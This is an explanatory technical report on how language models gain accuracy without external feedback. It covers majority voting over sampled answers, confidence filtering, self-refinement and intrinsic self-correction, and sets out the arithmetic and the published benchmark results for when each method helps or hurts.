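# How language models improve without external feedback: self-consistency, self-refinement, bootstrapping and the coherence objective

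## What does it mean for a language model to improve without feedback?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually improve such a model by giving it information about which of its answers are right. People write or grade answers, a program runs the code the model wrote, or a stronger model supplies corrections. This information is called external feedback because it comes from outside the model. Since about 2022, researchers have also studied methods that don't use it. In the simplest, self-consistency, the model answers one question many times and the most frequent final answer is chosen. In self-refinement, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. Other methods train the model on answers it already tends to give consistently. Some of these methods raise accuracy substantially, even though the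 model never receives information about whether its answers are right.

Such improvement seems to come from nothing. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ask, "Where does the 'supervision' come from?" Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the problem using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that reworking data cannot create information the data did not contain. A model that learns only from its own outputs is reworking its own data.

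The usual explanation is that these methods add no new knowledge but bring out some of what the pretrained model already has and doesn't reliably show in a single answer. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat self-improvement as a computational problem of getting at what the model contains, not a statistical problem of learning something new. Qiu and colleagues trace the missing supervision to the pretrained prior, the probabilities over answers that the model learned from its training text. On this view, "without feedback" describes only the improvement stage, which is unsupervised. The pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, meaning it learns from both examples with known answers and examples without them.

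### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Sydney 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model answers Sydney every time, and a test that looks only at the answer scores it zero. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Sydney rises to about 0.60 and Canberra falls to about 0.38. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

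The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(a₁ | question) × P(a₂ | question, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | question, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, the best continuation of A has probability 0.5, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A, so its answer has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method works for every model, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. They offer this gap as one concrete way a model could have knowledge it doesn't express,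 since it can score an answer highly and still rarely produce it.

Most of the methods also rely on chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Two samples can then reach the same answer through different reasoning, so the total probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to it. Many samples can be used to estimate that sum, while one greedy pass reveals very little about it.

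The experiments use base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. This further training usually uses answers that people wrote or rated, so a good deal of human feedback has already shaped the model before any feedback-free method begins. Both kinds of model can also pick up a task from in-context examples, which are solved cases placed in the prompt before the new question. For example, a prompt that lists "great film: positive" and "dull plot: negative" makes "positive" the likely continuation after "loved it". These examples can also be the model's own answers. Its answer to one question then shifts the probabilities of its answer to the next, so answers to quite different questions can support or undermine each other.

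### What single answers leave out

A language model may hold knowledge that its answers do not show. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that, on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, the top answer of LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, was right 17.2% of the time, while the right answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. Five guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one, and the increase does not show that the model itself could pick the right answer from the five.

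Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. Using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, they compared scores based only on the model's token probabilities with scores from a linear classifier applied to its internal activations. Across three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the classifier ranked answers better by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

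This result is limited as an explanation of feedback-free improvement because Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. The information is in the activations, but they needed labels to read it out. Their study also shows a limit on any method that works by sampling, such as voting, which can't select an answer the model never produces. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those 1,000 attempts.

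If these methods only draw out abilities a model already has, they should do little for a weak model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern for Gemma 3 models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. After training on their own unsupervised judgements, the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the four-billion-parameter model improved by 31.2% relative to its starting accuracy. The paper puts the minimum useful starting accuracy at roughly 30%. One family of puzzles and a few model sizes are weak evidence for a threshold, but the larger gain in the stronger model is what the usual answer predicts.

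### Where the boundary runs

The literature uses "self-improvement" and "self-correction" loosely, including for methods that rely on external feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the stricter term "intrinsic self-correction" for revising an answer with no external or human feedback, and counted other models, tools and knowledge sources as external. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), lists the outside sources that published methods have used: code executors, proof assistants, search engines, Wikipedia, human comments, stronger models and, in some cases, the correct answers themselves.

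Majority voting and self-criticism count as improvement without external feedback, but the well-known Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) does not, despite its name. Although the model writes its own reasoning, the method relies on gold labels, meaning reference answers, to choose which reasoning to train on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write out reasoning for thousands of training questions. They kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the new model. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, because without hints the loop stopped solving new problems. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

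*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder case because it uses no human questions or answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program. The result becomes the correct answer to a new exercise, in which the model has to predict the output. In other exercises, the model has to recover an input or the program. It gets a higher reward for writing exercises it solves only occasionally, and no reward for those it always or never solves. The "zero" refers to data. The model still gets plenty of feedback, because Python checks every answer and does not share the model's mistakes.

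Proof checkers count as external feedback for the same reason. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction as this report between intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own outputs or probabilities, and external ones, such as running code or checking a proof in the formal language Lean. They also count rewards for correctly predicting the next words of existing documents as external, since the document determines what is correct. They call all of these methods "unsupervised" because no human labels anything, so an unsupervised method in their terminology can still have external feedback.

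In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), as in Absolute Zero, the model writes its own questions. For problems with a single final answer, it is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its samples share. This vote replaces Absolute Zero's interpreter, so for these problems the method counts as improvement without external feedback.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a gain made with external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Feedback-free studies can still use gold labels to measure accuracy, but using those labels to decide when the model should stop revising or training is a form of external feedback.

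### Selecting, revising, retraining

Surveys classify these methods in several ways. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits every method into a self-evaluation step and a self-update step, which changes either the response or the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups methods first by whether they modify the model's weights or the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools), then by the form of the self-generated signal. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) organizes the field as a cycle of acquiring data, selecting it, training on it and refining answers when the model is used, with evaluation throughout.

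Where the gains come from depends most on what the method does with the answers and which answers it compares.

| Method | What it does | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Selects an answer | Samples for one question |
| Self-refinement | Revises an answer | Successive drafts |
| Debate between copies of a model | Revises, then selects | Several copies' answers to one question |
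| Training on the majority answer | Changes the weights | Samples for one question |
| Training on confidence | Changes the weights | Nothing across answers; uses the model's own probabilities |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | Selects labels for a dataset, then changes the weights | Answers to different questions |

The method in the last row differs from the others because it compares answers across questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. Comparing across questions can expose an answer that the model gives every time but that fits badly with its other answers, which a vote on a single question cannot do. Qiu and colleagues' proposal that most of these methods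 maximise one quantity, called coherence, also relies on comparisons across questions.

### Agreement as a number and as a reward

Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o several times how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!" and got 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Entropy measures how spread out such answers are. It is the sum of each answer's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign changed. Here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is about 0.971 bits. Five identical answers would give zero, and an even split between two answers would give one bit. The string contains five full stops, so all five answers were wrong, and reducing the entropy to zero would only have made the model consistently wrong.

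Training models toward low entropy predates language models of this kind. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained on labelled examples as usual but added a penalty for uncertain predictions on unlabelled ones. They stressed that unlabelled data help only under an assumption linking inputs to labels, which in their case was that the classes are well separated. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained on the model's most probable class for each unlabelled example as if it were the true label, which he argued is equivalent to minimizing entropy.

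Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's new probability times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. If training moved GPT-4o's probabilities for two answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from the old distribution would be about 0.33 bits. Trainers use KL divergence to limit how far a model moves from its old distribution.

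In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training step makes high-reward answers more probable. A common objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With a gold label, the reward can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Replacing the gold label with the majority answer among the model's own samples makes the reward intrinsic and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

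The algorithm in many of these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and judges each against the group:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

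A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers get the same reward, because the standard deviation is then small.

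Liang and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B-Instruct the full-stop question, and it answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A majority reward gives 1 to each of the four wrong answers and 0 to the correct answer, 5. These rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and the correct one gets −2.

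## Why does voting over many sampled answers help?

A vote over Llama3's five answers to the full-stop question would have chosen a wrong one. On most tests of reasoning, however, the most frequent of many answers is right more often than a single answer is. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting of this kind under the name self-consistency. It has four steps:

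1. Give the model the question, after a few solved examples that show their working. (For arithmetic, the prompt had eight examples written by people.)
2. Sample m complete responses independently, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, for example the number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

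If a₁ … aₘ are the extracted answers, the rule is:

chosen answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if response i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. The argmax picks the answer with the most votes. The accuracy of this procedure with k samples is called maj@k.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct solutions, even when they use different steps, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

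### Adding up the reasoning paths

A vote counts every sampled solution that reaches an answer, so the winning answer can differ from the one in the single most probable solution. Suppose three solutions to a problem each have probability 0.10 and end in 18, while a fourth has probability 0.15 and ends in 26. The most probable solution gives 26, but the model reaches 18 twice as often, so a vote over many samples gives 18.

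Wang and colleagues compared voting with keeping only the most probable answer, using the same samples from GPT-3. Both improved accuracy, but voting improved it much more.

Each vote can also be weighted by the probability of the whole response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM scored 74.4% with a plain count and 59.9% with these weights. Sampling already makes probable responses appear more often, so the weights count probability twice. Long responses also differ so widely in probability that one can outweigh all the others combined. With the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the weight instead, the votes counted nearly equally and PaLM scored 74.1%.

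### How much voting adds

The original experiments sampled 40 answers per question from UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3, which range from 20 to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, and the stronger GPT-3 version's from 60.1% to 78.0%. The weakest model, UL2, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

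Those models are now far out of date. Current models are usually trained to write long chains of thought before answering, and a single answer from them is much more likely to be correct. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much voting still helped open reasoning models. They used two high-school mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

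| Model | Test | One answer | Vote over 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |

These gains are substantial, but they take a great deal of extra computation. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, going from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra solutions per question and about 100 million extra tokens.

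Voting can add little on easier tests because models already solve most of the problems. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with fifteen. The model solved at most eight more problems and used about fifteen times as many tokens.

Voting can add only a few points and still remove a large share of the remaining errors, though. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four open models that reason at length with four that do not. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but it removed a quarter of the errors in both groups, because the reasoning models made far fewer errors to begin with. On four other benchmarks, voting removed 16%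 of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

These results suggest that voting still helps reasoning models wherever they have room to improve. The results come from 2025 models, mostly open ones, so it is unclear how much voting helps the strongest closed models of late 2026.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that one sample is right. For an odd number of samples k, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

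P(vote is right) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k samples are right. With p = 0.6 and five samples, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. With 25 samples it is right 85% of the time, and with 101 samples 98%. If p is 0.4, adding samples makes the vote less accurate. It is right 32% of the time with five samples, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785.

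With more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single rival. What matters then is how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and takes five samples, with ties broken at random:

- If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, the vote is right 32% of the time.
- If two wrong answers have probability 0.3 each, it is right 45% of the time.
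- If six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, it is right 60% of the time.

Single-answer accuracy is the same in all three cases, but with unlimited samples the vote would always be wrong in the first case and always right in the other two.

In general, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Accuracy on a whole test therefore tends to the share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct, and this can be lower than the accuracy of a single sample. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked this out for tests that mix easy and hard questions. Suppose that on 60% of two-answer questions the model is right with probability 0.85, and on the other 40% with probability 0.4. Their formula then gives:

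| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A few votes are enough to get the easy questions right, and after that extra votes only lower accuracy on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 checked factual claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes the winning verdict would be wrong every time.

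Hard tests can have many such questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy may not have fallen, because a drop from 20% to zero on one question is smaller than a rise from 60% to 100% on another. Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better, but the paper found no way to identify them from agreement, entropy or the probability of the answer token.

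### Stopping early

The compute needed for voting grows in proportion to the number of samples, and much of it goes to questions where the vote was settled after the first few. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, samples one response at a time and stops once the answers have converged. According to Loo, it used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested a similar rule on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to GPQA Diamond and AIME questions, with 50 samples per question. Stopping at consensus used 19.8 samples on average, 60% fewer than the full 50. The vote was wrong 60.3% of the time with or without early stopping. Agreement was therefore a good predictor of whether more samples would change the vote, even though the vote was usually wrong.

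### Weighting and filtering by confidence

A plain vote counts a careful solution and a muddled one equally. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, tries to tell them apart using the model's own token probabilities. At each position i it takes the k most probable next tokens and computes:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

A high value means that the model is confident, although the minus sign makes this look like a measure of uncertainty. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the value for k = 2 is 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the value is 2.31, because the logarithm of 0.01 is a large negative number.

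DeepConf averages these values over stretches of the solution. An average over the whole text can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong, so some versions use only the least confident stretches. Another version uses the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then discards the less confident solutions and weights each remaining solution's vote by its confidence.

Nearly all of the gain seems to come from discarding solutions. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 solutions and weighted them by average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a plain vote's across fourteen combinations of model and test. Althoubi similarly found that, in 280 comparisons, no form of confidence weighting significantly beat plain voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

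Keeping only the most confident tenth of solutions, judged by their last 2,048 tokens, had much larger effects. DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. But GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confidence in wrong solutions. HMMT has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek's gain is about four problems. Keeping 90% of the solutions is safer but gains less. Choosing between the two settings by their test scores would use external feedback.

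Confidence is also an inconsistent guide to correctness. Althoubi tested the same Qwen3-8B weights with reasoning mode on and off. A high probability on the answer token was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Outside mathematics, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of a set of website tasks, compared with 43.2% for plain voting.

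DeepConf is more convincing as a way to save computation. It can run while the model is still writing. The software uses sixteen full solutions to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later solution that drops below it. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, this cut the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7%, with an accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

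### Answers that cannot be counted

Voting works when two responses can end in exactly the same answer, but two summaries of a report, or two programs for the same task, will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two responses agree.

Universal self-consistency, which researchers at Google proposed in 2023, leaves that judgement to the model. The prompt contains all the sampled responses, and the model picks the one most consistent with the rest. This removes the need for a fixed answer format. However, the outcome depends on how well the model compares long texts, and all the responses have to fit into one prompt.

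Loo's experiments used a selector of this kind even though the questions had short answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and declined after fifteen. Loo attributes the decline to noise from the extra samples. The selector could equally be the cause, since it had more text to compare, and a test of 250 questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

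### When samples share an error

Voting removes mistakes that scatter, and it confirms mistakes that repeat. Althoubi measures how far a model's errors repeat by the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, and four give one answer and two give another, C is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. On GPQA Diamond, which has three wrong options per question, C would be 0.33 if errors were spread evenly. For Qwen3-8B, C was 0.65 with reasoning off and 0.77 with reasoning on. C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

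Despite this, voting is about as useful for reasoning models, because reasoning also makes the model wrong less often. Questions on which fewer than half the samples were right became 2.7 times less common.

High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In Ding's data, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the shared answer was still wrong 48% of the time. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%. This suggests that the model partly favoured certain positions in the list, so its samples could agree for reasons unrelated to the science. The sample is small, and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys.

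*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for what correlated votes are worth. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, then n votes vary as much as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. Samples from one model are independent draws on any given question, so the correlation arises because questions vary in difficulty. If one sample gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, and the next sample will probably get it wrong too.

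Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, any number of samples from one model counts as at most 1.25 independent votes, while a group of different models could reach about 2.4. In practice, three different models beat three samples from the best model by only 2.7 points on average.

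Mixing models has limited benefit because different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and that the overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. In Chen's study, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, so no vote among them could have got those right.

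*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can limit voting. When models missed a question on its legal benchmark, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, though some of it must also come from weaker models outvoting a stronger one. Identifying the best model requires gold labels.

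Even a perfect way of choosing among the samples would leave many errors. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems and took 16 samples for each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases.

Ma and Zhang then looked for ways to correct wrong votes. They drew eight more responses from the same model and changed the answer only if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This rarely changed the answer. Next they had the model write eight programs to solve the problem, ran them, and applied the same rule to the results. That corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Running the programs is a form of external feedback, but the experiment does not show whether the gain came from running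 the code or from writing the solution as code.

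## Can a model improve an answer by criticising and rewriting it?

A vote can only choose among answers the model has already produced. Rewriting could in principle reach an answer that none of the samples contained, because the model has its draft and a list of the draft's faults in front of it when it tries again. In 2023, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop that most later work copies or criticises. One model does everything, using three prompts:

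1. The generation prompt asks for a draft.
2. The feedback prompt shows the model the task and its latest draft, and asks for specific improvements.
3. The rewrite prompt shows the task with all earlier drafts and feedback, and asks for a new draft.

If M is the model, x the task and yₜ the draft after t rewrites, the loop is:

feedbackₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(rewrite prompt, x, y₀, feedback₀, …, yₜ, feedbackₜ)

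The second and third steps repeat until the feedback includes a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or until they have run four times. Each prompt contains worked examples, and every example of feedback includes a concrete change. In one case, the draft program added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback was that this was slow and that the program could use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead, and the rewritten program did.

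### Large gains in style, almost none in mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | Draft | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered, with a check for sense | 4.4 | 61.3 |
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
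| Make code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Invent an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Make code faster | Programs sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solve grade-school maths problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

GPT-4 judged which output was better, and its choices matched people's 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. People also compared the outputs without knowing which was the draft.

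The difference between the tasks seems to come from the feedback. A wrong step in a plausible calculation is harder to notice than a missing word. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed attempts at maths and code. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly.

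### Accuracy that fell after revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested the loop on questions with a single right answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The paper ran this both without outside information and with gold labels, which it used to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right.

| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, no labels | Stopped by gold labels |
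|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's two-point drop on CommonsenseQA is four questions and could be noise. The larger drops are well beyond what noise would explain.

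Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction on these tests, but they had used gold labels to decide when to stop, which is a substantial advantage. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. A program that replaced each answer known to be wrong with a random untried option, and did so twice, would fix half of the errors. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% in the table.

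Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the wording of the review prompt. One version, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", presumes that there are problems. No prompt in the paper improved accuracy, but more neutral wording did less harm. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, though Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds.

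The paper also questioned one of Self-Refine's largest gains, on the task of writing with 20 to 30 concepts. The original prompts did not clearly tell the model to use all of them until the feedback stage. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision with the original prompts raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. With the missing instruction added to the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

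### The keep-and-fix identity

Two rates determine whether revision pays. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, k the share of right answers the model keeps, and f the share of wrong answers it fixes. Then:

new accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f

Revision raises accuracy only if this is greater than a, which rearranges to:

f > a(1 − k) / (1 − a)

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and keeps 95% of its right answers. It loses 3.5 points of accuracy and has 30 points of errors from which to win them back, so it must fix more than 3.5/30, or 11.7%, of its errors to gain anything. The threshold rises steeply with accuracy:

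| First-answer accuracy | Errors the model must fix, if it keeps 95% of right answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 5% |
| 70% | more than 11.7% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |

When initial accuracy is above about 95.2%, revision lowers it even if the model fixes every error. A stronger model therefore needs to be much better at leaving right answers alone. Using gold labels to stop revision once an answer is correct sets k, the share of right answers kept, to 1, so revision can fix wrong answers without losing right ones.

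The identity also implies that if k and f stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would move toward f / (f + 1 − k) wherever it started. With k at 0.95 and f at 0.20, that value is 80%, so more rounds would raise the accuracy of a model that began at 70% and lower that of one that began at 90%.

### When revision pays

Several studies in 2026 counted how many right answers models lost and how many wrong answers they fixed, so their results fit directly into the identity. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini Pro. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Claude Haiku kept all of its right answers and fixed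 about 74% of its errors, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%.

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model kept 62% of its right answers and fixed 20% of its errors, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Revision helped more on the BBEH tasks whose answers two judge models had rated easier to verify.

Gains from a very low starting point are weaker evidence that revision helps. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%. It abandoned 63% of its right answers and fixed 17% of its wrong ones. Guessing among seven options would score about 14%, so a model that starts at 13.5% has few right answers to lose by revising. The study also did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as voting.

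Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covered many more models, though all of them were open-weight. Across 29 models, one round of revision lowered accuracy in:

- 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage
- 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K
- 9 of 26 cases on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations

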